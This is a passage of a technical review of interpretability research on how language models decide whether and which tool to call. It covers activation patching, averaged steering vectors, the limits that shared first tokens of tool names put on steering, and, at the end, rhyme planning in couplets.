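The same patches can make different sites seem important, depending on how their effects are scored. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, Zhang and Nanda compared effects at the last token of the subject's name with effects at its middle tokens. The last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by the logit difference. A researcher who used probabilities would conclude that the model handles the fact mostly at the last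 token, although the effects are nearly even by logit difference.

Measuring probabilities can also hide parts that work against an answer. In the task with two names, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head counted as harmful if patching it lowered the probability by at least 0.027, and one of the two heads known to oppose the right answer fell short of that threshold. A search for parts that suppress tool calls would have the same problem on prompts where the probability of a call was already close to zero.

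The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model lowers the wrong answer's logit and so looks like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

Gong and colleagues use two simpler scores: the share of prompts on which the call marker becomes the most likely first token, and the marker's logit. The logit shows partial effects that the share misses. But a patch can also raise the marker's logit just by raising every token's logit, which would not make the marker the most likely token. The two scores together are therefore better evidence than either alone.

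### From the verb to the end of the prompt

Gong and colleagues built 500 pairs of requests for Qwen3-8B from programming tasks in Python, Java and C++. In each pair, one request opens with an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) and the other with an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). They used 300 pairs to estimate the vector described below and 200 to test it. They turned off the model's written reasoning, so its first token was either the marker or the start of a text answer.

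They patched one layer at a time at two positions, the verb and the last token of the prompt. The patch worked at the verb in the lower layers and at the last token in higher layers. Copying the last token's state at the input to layer 24 made the model call a tool on all 200 held-out analysis prompts.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, numbered from 0, so twelve still run after this patch. Their attention heads can still read "discuss" at its own position, but they do not undo the change. The result would be trivial only if the patch came after the final layer.

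A linear probe would have suggested a much earlier layer. At the last position, it could already distinguish execution prompts from analysis prompts at layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9. The probe can detect the verb well before the model forms the state that controls the call.

### The averaged difference vector

Copying a whole state carries over everything that differs between the two runs. To isolate what the pairs have in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the two states at layer 24 over the 300 training pairs:

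$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{execution}}) - h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{analysis}})\right).$$

They then added $\mu$ to the last token's state on held-out analysis prompts and subtracted it on held-out execution prompts. Before any change, the marker's average logit was 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17.

| Change | Logit before | Logit after | Difference | Divided by 7.17 |
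|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $\mu$ to analysis prompts | 25.11 | 32.50 | +7.39 | 1.03 |
| Subtract $\mu$ from execution prompts | 32.28 | 24.80 | −7.48 | 1.04 |

Gong and colleagues call the first ratio sufficiency and the second necessity. Both are slightly above 1, so the vector moved the logit a little further than the verb did. The vector also switched the first token on every prompt, in both directions.

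An average close to 1 is partly expected by construction, because adding $\mu$ moves the average analysis state in the training pairs exactly onto the average execution state. The stronger finding is that one fixed vector switched each of the 200 held-out pairs. The name "necessity" overstates what the second test shows, because subtracting $\mu$ pushes the state toward the opposite choice as well as removing information.

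Another of their experiments is a better test of necessity. Most of the difference along $\mu$ arises in layers 20 to 23, where the feed-forward layers contribute 77.7% of it. Gong and colleagues swapped the outputs of these feed-forward layers between the two prompts of each pair. At layer 24, they then restored the original value of one number, the state's projection onto $\mu$, which measures how far the state lies along that direction. For comparison, they restored everything else instead.

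| Share of prompts that lead to a call | Execution prompts | Analysis prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Outputs exchanged | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Outputs exchanged, projection reset | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Outputs exchanged, everything except the projection reset | 58.0% | 99.5% |

The model's choice mostly follows the projection. In the last row, the projection on execution prompts was only about a quarter of the way from its analysis value to its execution value (15.78 out of 60.06), yet the model still called the tool on 58% of them. The switching point therefore seems to be closer to the analysis value, which fits a model that tends to call the tool unless something stops it.

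Such a vector also works at layers other than 24. Gong and colleagues fitted separate vectors at layers 22 to 25 and tested them on other pairs. Adding the vector produced calls on 82% of analysis prompts at layer 22 and on all of them at layers 23 to 25. Subtracting it left calls on 45.7% of execution prompts at layer 22, 12% at layer 23 and none at layers 24 and 25. Layer 24 is therefore the first of the four where both changes work completely. A random vector of the same length also had its largest effect there, producing calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, compared with at most 0.3% at the other three layers.

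### Other tools and longer tasks

The vector comes from requests about code with a single tool. Gong and colleagues tried it on web searches, database queries and e-mails, with 100 new pairs of prompts for each. The vector induced a call on every prompt that normally led to text and suppressed every normal call, while a random vector of the same length changed nothing. They had rescaled the vector using training pairs from each new domain, so the result shows that its direction carries over but doesn't test whether its length does. The new prompts also kept the layout of the old ones, and the two prompts in each pair still differed only in the first word of the request.

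τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, is a harder test. The telecom conversations were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools. Gong and colleagues applied the original vector at the model's next decision without rescaling it. On Qwen3-8B, subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it induced calls in 70.0% of the cases where the model would have answered in text. Random vectors suppressed 1.5% and induced none.

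They repeated the test on six other models, each with a vector from its own prompt pairs:

| Model | Calls suppressed | Same, random vector | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
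| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 45.0% |

Random vectors induced no calls in any model. The weakest induction, 7.5% for Qwen3.5-4B, is surprising because that model's vector came from telecom conversations.

A random disturbance can suppress a tool call more easily than it can induce one, because it only has to lift one other token above the marker to suppress a call but must lift the marker above every other token to induce one. A further test used requests without an explicit command, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". Subtracting 1.5 times the vector suppressed all the calls in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A random vector of the same length suppressed 16.2% in Qwen3-8B but 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B, so most of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B could come from disturbance alone.

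In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) independently found a direction that also affects calls to many tools. They ranked a few thousand questions by the probability of the call marker, rather than using matched prompts, and subtracted the average state of the lowest-ranked questions from that of the highest-ranked. In a Qwen3-4B model with a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, adding twice this vector at layer 22 raised the share of questions that led to a call from 7% to 82%. Subtracting the vector also made calls less likely for six tools that were not used to build it, such as translation and weather. For five of the six, it had a stronger effect than a vector built from that tool's own requests.

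The steered model still mostly picked a suitable tool. All its calls on factual questions went to search, 99% of those on arithmetic problems to the calculator, and 90% of those on text and date tasks to Python. The direction therefore affects whether the model calls a tool much more than which tool it calls, although the unsteered model made too few calls for a good comparison. Averaged differences can also change which tool a model calls, as Wu and colleagues found when they built vectors from requests for different named tools.

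### A standing tendency to call

Execution verbs might create a signal to call a tool, or analysis verbs might suppress an existing tendency to call one. Gong and colleagues argue for suppression. They removed parts of the system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's request, and measured the average probability that the first token would be the call marker. They used "consider", "handle", "take", "use" and "process" as neutral verbs.

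| Parts of the system prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and call format | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role and call format | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role, filler as long as the tool description, and call format | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Call format only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The last row is unsurprising because the prompt spells out the marker in the format instructions. The row above it is more informative, because there the prompt had only the format instructions and listed no tool, and the model still opened a call almost regardless of the verb. So the tendency doesn't depend on having a useful tool. Describing the tool makes the model much more sensitive to the verb, and filler of the same length has a weaker effect.

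The case that analysis verbs suppress the tool call depends partly on the baseline. In a separate set of 300 tasks with the full system prompt, the model called the tool on 86.7% of requests with a neutral verb, on all requests with an execution verb and on none with an analysis verb. Compared with neutral verbs, analysis verbs lower the rate by 86.7 percentage points, while execution verbs raise it by only 13.3. But the neutral verbs "handle", "use" and "process" can be read as instructions to act. When the request gave the task with no verb, the model called the tool 32.3% of the time. Against that baseline, execution verbs raise the rate by 68 points and analysis verbs lower it by only 32.

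Evidence from inside the network supports suppression more directly. Gong and colleagues used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate a feed-forward layer as a sum of features. In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference along $\mu$ as features that were more active on execution prompts. Switching off five features that push against calling raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random suppressing features in the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The network therefore does suppress calls, but about a third of the measured contribution comes from the features that were more active on execution prompts.

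Whether a verb suppresses the call also depends on the tool. Requests to "review" led to a call 4% of the time with a tool for writing files, but every time with a tool for submitting reviews. The same change of tool reduced calls for "write" from 100% to 34%. The coarse choice to call a tool therefore seems to depend partly on how well the request fits the available tool.

Other models also lean toward calling. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied six models that often call a tool when they should ask the user for missing information. They measured $m$, the average activation of features linked to calling minus that of features linked to not calling, and fitted

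$$P(\text{call}) = \sigma(\beta m + \beta_0).$$

The offset $\beta_0$ was positive in all six models, so they favoured a call even when the two groups of features were equally active. But equal activity doesn't necessarily mean equal evidence for and against a call, because the zero point of $m$ depends on which features the researchers chose and how strongly those features usually respond. More convincingly, when Shi and colleagues shifted the hidden states to cancel the offset, accuracy on requests that needed no call rose by 4 to 17 percentage points in five of the six models, with little loss of accuracy on requests that did.

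### What the pairs and the first token leave out

Gong and colleagues kept a pair only if the execution verb led to a tool call and the analysis verb led to a text answer, which is why the starting rates are 100% and 0%. The 100% recovery at layer 24 therefore applies to requests where the verb decides the outcome. The τ²-Bench results better show how much control the vector gives in ordinary use.

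Gong and colleagues also scored only the first token. A response that begins with text and later calls a tool counts as a text answer, and Chen and colleagues note that some calls begin partway through a response. A response counts as a call if the marker is the most likely first token, even if an invalid tool name would follow. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the induced calls named a suitable tool or had valid arguments.

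The coding pairs could not have revealed the choice of tool in any case, because both prompts offered only the file-writing tool. The τ²-Bench conversations offered many tools, but the score again covered nothing after the marker. The study therefore locates a state that determines whether the model starts a call, which is the coarsest choice, but provides no evidence about where the model chooses which tool to call.

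The result for Qwen3-8B is much stronger evidence of an intermediate state than the results for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Gong and colleagues changed the state in Qwen3-8B with twelve layers left to run. In the other two models, they changed it at the input to the last of 32 layers, and control over the first token is close to trivial with only one layer left to run.

A compact vector also doesn't mean that a few parts of the network make the choice. An automated search found 18 components of Qwen3-8B whose outputs, copied together from the execution run, fully restored the score for a call. But random sets of the same size restored 98% of it on average, so full recovery is little evidence that those particular 18 make the choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control patches with unrelated states because a patch can improve a score without restoring the intended information.

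### Behaviour spread over a long answer

A single marker makes tool calls easy to score, but many behaviours have no such token. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend patching to these by scoring whole answers. For example, they ask a model "What is truth?" with an instruction to respond in prose, then with an instruction to respond in verse, and save both answers. They run the prose prompt again with one attention head's output copied from the verse run, and compute

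$$\log P(\text{verse answer} \mid \text{prose prompt, patched head}) - \log P(\text{prose answer} \mid \text{prose prompt, patched head}).$$

A high value means the head moves the model toward the whole verse answer. Because both answers already exist, nobody has to judge a new text for each patch. The researchers rank all the heads this way and steer only the highest-ranked ones.

They tested the method on verse, on refusing requests and on giving more critical feedback, with 50 pairs for each task and three models of about 10 to 14 billion parameters. A steered answer counted as a success only if another language model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all models, tasks and settings, the success rates were:

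| How the researchers chose the heads | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching, a faster estimate from gradients | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

These averages include many steering strengths that were too low or too high. At the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every case except refusal on one model. Success rates on new sets of prompts ranged from 10 to 30% for critical feedback, 40 to 80% for refusal and 20 to 80% for verse.

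Steering did not always require locating specific heads. On the original feedback prompts, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time, and for some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a chosen few. The ranking can therefore be used to find heads that are useful for steering, but it doesn't show that the behaviour depends on them alone.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not study tool calls, but their score could extend past the marker to the finer choices, because the probability of a complete call splits into parts:

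$$\log P(\text{call}) = \log P(\text{marker}) + \log P(\text{tool} \mid \text{marker}) + \log P(\text{arguments} \mid \text{marker, tool}).$$

The total alone would mix coarse and fine choices, since a head that only makes the marker more likely could score as high as one that changes which tool is called. Scoring each term separately would distinguish these heads.

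## Choosing among named tools, and where steering stops telling them apart

After a model opens a tool call, it still has to name a tool. Wu and colleagues study this finer choice. Their prompts list the tools, give the user's request, and end inside an open call, just after the quotation mark that precedes the tool's name. The model therefore only has to choose which tool to call. The main experiments use fifteen simple tools invented for the purpose, such as get_weather, send_email and calculate, and twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

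### Tool vectors

For each tool $i$, the researchers write a few requests that clearly call for it. They run the model on each request, save the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and average the saved states:

$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i^{(j)}.$$

This average is the tool vector, and the main experiments use $n = 2$. To read the model's choice on a new request, the researchers compare the model's state at the same position with every tool vector. They pick the tool with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

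To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add part of the difference between the two vectors:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a).$$

They usually make this change after the last layer, with $\alpha = 0.7$. They change only the state at the last prompt token, and the model then generates the rest of the call normally.

If a state starts exactly at $\bar h_a$, it reaches the midpoint between the two tool vectors at $\alpha = 0.5$ and is closer to $\bar h_b$ beyond that. The models roughly match this. In a test of several strengths on the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters, no calls switched at 0.3 and 85 to 100% switched at 0.7. By interpolation, half of them would switch at a strength between 0.50 and 0.61.

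The choice of example requests affects steering more than reading. When Wu and colleagues built the vectors for Gemma 3 4B from ambiguous requests such as "Put something on.", the nearest vector still gave the right tool for 26 of 30 requests. But steering succeeded in only 12 of 30 trials, down from 28 with the original examples.

### Switching among fifteen tools

Fifteen tools give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. The researchers built the tool vectors from two requests per tool and tested them on a third request. A full-name switch means the model wrote the target's complete name.

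| Model | Full-name switches out of 210 | Share | Share if only the first token counts | Target named without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 118 | 56% | 83% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 154 | 73% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 163 | 78% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 149 | 71% | 88% | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 161 | 77% | 98% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 163 | 78% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 153 | 73% | 100% | 2 |
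| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 | 60% | 81% | 0 |

On the three models examined most closely, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors of the same length produced the target in one or two pairs, about as often as no steering did.

Steering did not work on the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M. The model named the target tool in 14 of 210 pairs both with and without steering, which is what a model would score by always naming the same tool. Gemma 3 1B reached 66 of 210.

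The percentages are less precise than 210 trials would suggest, because the same fifteen requests and fifteen targets recur. When Wu and colleagues resampled both the requests and the tools, the 95% interval for Gemma 3 4B ran from 35 to 77%. The results also depend on which of the three requests they held out for testing. The count for Gemma 3 4B was 80, 104 or 119, and the main results use the request that gave 119.

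The method also works on real tool lists, though less well. With newly written requests for the airline tools of τ-bench, a benchmark similar to τ²-Bench, steering produced the target tool's full name in 14 of 30 pairs on Gemma 3 4B, 19 of 30 on Qwen 3 4B and 14 of 30 on Llama 3.1 8B. Without steering, or with a random vector, the models named the target at most once.

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, also used differences between average activations as steering vectors. Adding these vectors made three code-writing models much more likely to use a particular programming language or library. The vectors often worked even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice.

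### The ceiling set by shared first tokens

In the table, steering succeeds far more often when scored on the first token of the tool's name than on the full name. Most of the gap comes from get_weather, get_stock_price, get_news and get_directions, which all begin with the same token.

A change after the last layer affects only the next token, because no later layer or position reads the changed state. Steering there can therefore make the model write "get", but the model then completes the name from states that the researchers did not change. The consequences for the 210 pairs are:

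1. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs that go from one "get" tool to another. The first token is "get" with or without steering, so the model continues to the tool it would have named anyway. None of the 12 can switch.
2. There are 11 × 4 = 44 pairs that go from one of the other eleven tools to a "get" tool. Steering can produce "get", but what follows does not depend on which of the four was the target. Each starting tool can therefore reach at most one of them, which rules out 33 of the 44 pairs.
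3. That leaves 210 − 12 − 33 = 165 pairs, or 79%.

The same argument works for any list. If $N$ tools have names that begin with $G$ different tokens, each starting tool can reach at most one tool for each of the other $G-1$ first tokens, so

$$\text{largest possible share} = \frac{N(G-1)}{N(N-1)} = \frac{G-1}{N-1}.$$

Here $N = 15$ and $G = 12$, which again gives 11/14, or 165 of 210. The ceiling assumes that a model whose state is unchanged will produce the original name again after "get", and the eight larger models did so in every observed case.

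Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B, with 163 switches each, almost reach the ceiling. Gemma 3 4B reaches only 72% of it, so it must also fail for other reasons. One reason is that some requests hardly suit any other tool. For example, "Calculate 15 * 37" is hard to steer away from calculate.

Renaming the tools shows how much of the failure comes from the shared first token. When the researchers gave every tool a name with its own first token, full-name switches rose from 119 to 187 on Gemma 3 4B, from 150 to 188 on Qwen 3 4B and from 125 to 165 on Llama 3.1 8B. When they instead named the tools tool_00 to tool_14, all fifteen names shared a first token, so the ceiling was zero, and steering produced at most 2 switches out of 210 on any of seven models. Without steering, the three models above still picked the right tool for 80 to 100% of requests under these names, so they could tell the tools apart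 even though steering at the last layer almost never switched between them.

Wu and colleagues' abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website reports higher switching rates of 77 to 100%, and 93 to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. Scoring also seems to explain this difference. The original evaluation code checked only for the start of the tool's name or its first five characters, while the current paper recounts the results by full name.

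### What changes with depth

Steering at the last layer might only raise the logit, or score, of the target's first token. The model rescales the final state, then computes each token's logit as the dot product of the rescaled state with a fixed vector for that token. This vector, adjusted for the rescaling, is the token's output direction. Adding that direction to the state raises the token's logit without adding any information about tools.

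Wu and colleagues therefore compared several vectors of the same length at different layers. One was the difference between the two tool vectors. Another was the same difference without its output part, which is the component along the difference between the two names' output directions. They also tested the target name's output direction alone and a random vector. The table shows full-name switches out of 210 at a middle layer and at the last layer.

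| Model and layer | Tool difference | Tool difference without output part | Output direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 33 (last) | 119 | 0 | 136 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 113 | 45 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 35 (last) | 150 | 3 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 (last) | 125 | 0 | 159 | 2 |

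At the last layer, the output direction does at least as well as the tool difference, and on Qwen 3 4B it reaches the ceiling of 165. Removing the output part from the tool difference eliminates the effect, even though that part is small (its cosine with the whole vector is at most 0.25). Successful steering at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents a tool.

The middle layers give much better evidence. There, the output direction has little effect on Gemma and Llama, and the tool difference works almost as well with its output part removed. The remaining vector does not directly favour either name's first token, so it can change the name only through its effect on later layers. Removing the output directions of all fifteen tools also made little difference, leaving 91, 112 and 52 switches at the three middle layers.

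The ICML abstract describes only the last-layer pattern. It reports that the causal effect lies along the output direction of the target's first token and that the rest of the vector barely changes the choice. The current paper's comparison across layers shows that this pattern does not hold in the middle of the network.

The two directions differ clearly in effect only over a narrow range of layers. On Gemma 3 4B, the tool difference switched 5 pairs at layer 16 and 92 at layer 20, but by layer 23 the output direction switched almost as many pairs as the tool difference, 100 against 105. The researchers chose the middle layers in the table after seeing these results. When they repeated the comparison at the same layers with different test requests, the tool difference again did better in every case, with 36 to 108 switches against 0 to 33 for the output direction.

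An added vector can also push the model into states it would not reach by itself. To check how much of the model's natural choice lies along the tool difference, the researchers took two prompts of equal length that asked for different tools and subtracted the model's state on one from its state on the other. They then moved the state by this whole difference, by the part along the steering direction, or by the rest. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two tools' first tokens each change restored.

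| Model and layer | Whole difference | Part along steering direction | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 76% | 35% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 70% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 68% | 42% | 27% |

A random change of the same length as the part along the steering direction had an effect of less than 1% at these layers. The steering direction therefore accounts for more of the choice than anything else the researchers isolated, but not all of it. The rest of the change is about as long as the part along the steering direction and restores roughly half as much.

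### Heads and feed-forward layers

To find which parts of the network produce this state, Wu and colleagues took a request for one tool and replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time with its output on a request for a different tool. They measured how far the original tool's score fell, averaged over ten pairs of tools.

On Gemma 3 4B, a few attention heads stood out, including heads 0 and 1 in layer 17. The three strongest heads together had about 2.7 times the effect of the three strongest feed-forward layers. On Qwen 3 4B, the top three of each kind had about the same effect.

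The results do not support a general claim that attention heads choose the tool. Attention accounts for 80% of the summed effects on Gemma 3 4B and 88% on Qwen 3 4B, but heads far outnumber feed-forward layers in both models. Gemma has 272 heads and 34 feed-forward layers, and Qwen has 1,152 heads and 36 feed-forward layers. An average feed-forward layer has about twice the effect of an average head on Gemma and about four times the effect on Qwen.

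A second experiment patched whole attention or feed-forward modules at particular positions, with 16 pairs of prompts per model. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, patching the feed-forward module at the words of the request moved the logit difference 34% of the way to the other tool. Later in the network, the last prompt token was the position that mattered. Patching the attention module there moved the difference by 44% at layer 23 of Gemma and by 41% at layer 24 of Qwen. Attention heads about two-thirds of the way through the network thus seem to bring information about the requested tool to the end of the prompt. Steering starts to work at a similar depth in these two models.

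Patching the last feed-forward module had the opposite effect in both models, widening the gap in favour of the original tool by about 24%. This module usually lowers the score of whichever tool is ahead. The other tool was ahead in the run that supplied the patch, so copying the module's output lowered that tool's score.

### Reading the tool or reading the request

Wu and colleagues also compared the nearest tool vector with a text-only baseline. They gave the user's request, without the tool list, to BGE-small. BGE-small is a sentence encoder, a small network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

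On BFCL, the encoder found the right tool for 81% of requests. Choosing the nearest tool vector was right for 74% with Gemma 3 4B, 66% with Gemma 3 12B and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. On MetaTool, where each request comes with ten similar tools, the encoder reached 75%, while hidden states reached 72% with Gemma 3 4B, 43% with Qwen 3 4B and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. These results give almost no evidence that the hidden states contain more than the request.

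The baseline also weakens a claim in the ICML abstract about base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In it, Wu and colleagues report that base models named the right tool for only 2 to 10% of BFCL requests, while the nearest vector identified it for 69 to 82%. They took this as a sign that base models encode the right tool before they can produce its name. But an encoder that never calls tools can be used to identify the right tool about as well, so the base models' internal states may just record what the user asked for.

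A better test keeps the topic fixed. The researchers collected states from τ-bench conversations about airline bookings, just before the model named a tool, and trained a linear probe to predict which tool it would name. With five to nine tools per model, the probe was right in 61 to 89% of cases, compared with at most 27 to 57% for always guessing the most common tool and 8 to 25% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The states therefore differ according to which tool the model is about to name, even when every conversation has the same broad topic.

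The probe does not depend on the tools' names either. The researchers replaced the names with tags such as act_A and act_B, then reassigned the tags so that every tool had a new one. Probes trained with one assignment worked about as well with the other. But these comparisons did not include a sentence encoder, so the wording of the conversation could still be enough to predict the next tool.

A small experiment with the tool list addresses that problem more directly. For each of the fifteen tools, the researchers kept the request the same but deleted the requested tool from the list. Each of the three models named a substitute from the list in 10 to 13 of the 15 cases. At the last layer, the tool vector nearest the hidden state predicted the substitute in 22 of 35 cases after the deletion, compared with 7 of 35 before it. An encoder that reads only the request would give the same answer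 both times, so the hidden state reflects which tools are available as well as what the user wants.

### Similar tools, domains and long lists

When steering fails to separate two tools, the cause may be the intervention or the tool vectors, and it can be hard to tell which. One example comes from ToolBench, a large collection of real programming interfaces (APIs). Wu and colleagues took fifteen APIs, three from each of five subject domains, and steered between APIs in different domains. On the eight larger models, steering moved the call to the right domain in 87 to 100% of 30 pairs, but to the right API in only 23 to 37%.

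On Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, a direction built only from the domains' average vectors produced a call to the target API on exactly the same pairs as the direction built for the particular APIs. In another 30 pairs, where both APIs came from the same domain, steering never switched the call. So the vector controlled the coarser choice of domain and had no separate effect on the choice of API.

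However, the three APIs in each domain also share their first token. Steering from a given API can therefore produce at most one of the three in each other domain, which limits full-name success to about a third, close to the observed 23 to 37%. Within a domain, the limit is zero. The experiment would have given these results even if the tool vectors distinguished the APIs perfectly. Without steering, the models named the intended API in 28 to 30 of the 30 same-domain pairs, so they do distinguish the APIs. They might choose the API only after writing the domain's prefix, in which case the choice would not yet be present in the state at the end of the prompt.

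Longer lists may run into the same limit. In another experiment on the same three models, full-name success fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150, while first-token success stayed at 90% or above. The decline was uneven, and two of the models scored higher with 100 tools than with 75. If the names of 150 tools began with only 38 different tokens, full-name success could not exceed 37/149, or 25%, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the vectors for individual tools became less distinct.

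Shared tokens cannot explain every failure. On Gemma 3 4B, steering failed in all ten trials with a set of ten near-synonymous sports APIs, even when the researchers counted only the first part of the name. The vectors for these tools are nearly parallel. If two tool vectors have the same length $r$ and cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them is

$$\lVert \bar h_b - \bar h_a \rVert = r\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

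The distance is 0.63$r$ at a cosine of 0.80, but only 0.20$r$ at 0.98. The steering vector is therefore short at 0.98, and with two example requests per tool, much of it may reflect the wording of those requests rather than the tools.

Not all near-synonyms behave like the sports APIs. The researchers tested twelve fixed pairs of tools, with four trials each:

| Pair | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
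|---|---|---|---|
| book_flight to cancel_flight | 4/4 (0.92) | 4/4 (0.77) | 2/4 (0.91) |
| find_flights to search_flights | 2/4 (0.99) | 3/4 (0.97) | 2/4 (0.99) |
| get_weather to fetch_weather | 2/4 (1.00) | 2/4 (0.97) | 2/4 (0.99) |
| play_song to play_track | 0/4 (0.98) | 0/4 (0.95) | 2/4 (0.99) |
| send_email to send_message | 0/4 (0.96) | 0/4 (0.89) | 0/4 (0.98) |

The cosine similarity of the two tool vectors is in brackets. Similarity alone does not predict failure. The send_email tool never switched to send_message on Qwen at a similarity of 0.89, while get_weather switched to fetch_weather in half the trials at a similarity of 0.97. The two pairs with the worst results also have names that begin with the same word, so the first-token limit may have contributed.

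A larger test on MetaTool shows a more gradual effect. Steering switched 64 to 68% of 995 requests to another of the ten candidate tools. When tool pairs were ranked by how similar their vectors were, steering succeeded 47 to 57% of the time in the most similar third and 67 to 84% of the time in the least similar third.

### Arguments that follow the tool name

When steering changes the tool, the arguments usually change too. In one test, Wu and colleagues steered the request "Calculate 15 * 37" to the translation tool, and all three models passed "15 * 37" as text to translate, with English as the target language. When they steered "Set alarm for 7am" to the stock-price tool, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B filled in Apple's ticker symbol, which was not in the request.

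This might suggest that the steering vector contains information about arguments. To check, the researchers wrote the target tool's name into the prompt instead of editing the hidden states. The table shows how often each model then used the right argument structure for the new tool, in 30 pairs per model.

| Model | Tool name written into the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 70% |
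| Qwen 3 4B | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 43% |

The gap for Llama disappears when the comparison includes only the 23 pairs in which steering changed the name. The arguments therefore follow from the name, regardless of how it was produced. Even the written name led to the right structure in only 27 to 70% of cases, so switching the full name often doesn't produce a usable call.

The researchers also tried to change an argument while keeping the tool the same. On Gemma 3 4B, they steered requests about Tokyo toward Paris, and the argument stayed the same in all 30 trials. They suggest that the model picks a tool from a short, fixed list but takes an argument from the request as it writes. But they changed only the state at the last prompt token, before the model had written the tool's name. At the last layer, where the main experiments intervene, this test could not have succeeded,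 because the first token of the tool's name would stay the same and every later token would depend on unchanged states. They did not try changing the state at the position where the model writes the argument.

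## Information that can be read but does not drive the choice

In the tool-call study by Gong and colleagues, a probe at the end of the prompt could distinguish execution requests from analysis requests at layer 1, but copying the state at that position changed the choice only in much higher layers. Probing and patching can also point to different positions, as they clearly do in rhyming couplets.

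Suppose a model has to continue "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with a line that rhymes, and it writes "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The rhyme sound is the coarse choice, and the final word ("night" rather than "light") is the fine one. Neither is needed until the end of the line, so researchers check whether the model already encodes the rhyme at the line break, the last token before the second line starts.

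### A rhyme that probes can read at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of each model's own second line, and tested the probes on 200 more. In ordinary text, such probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, the probes did far better.

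They also did better at the line break than at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3 the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models.

For patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied a state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, had the model write the second line 20 times per pair, and counted how many of these lines rhymed with "fear". After one successful patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear." The table shows the results for four of the models when Ma and Rui copied the states of all layers at one token.

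| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
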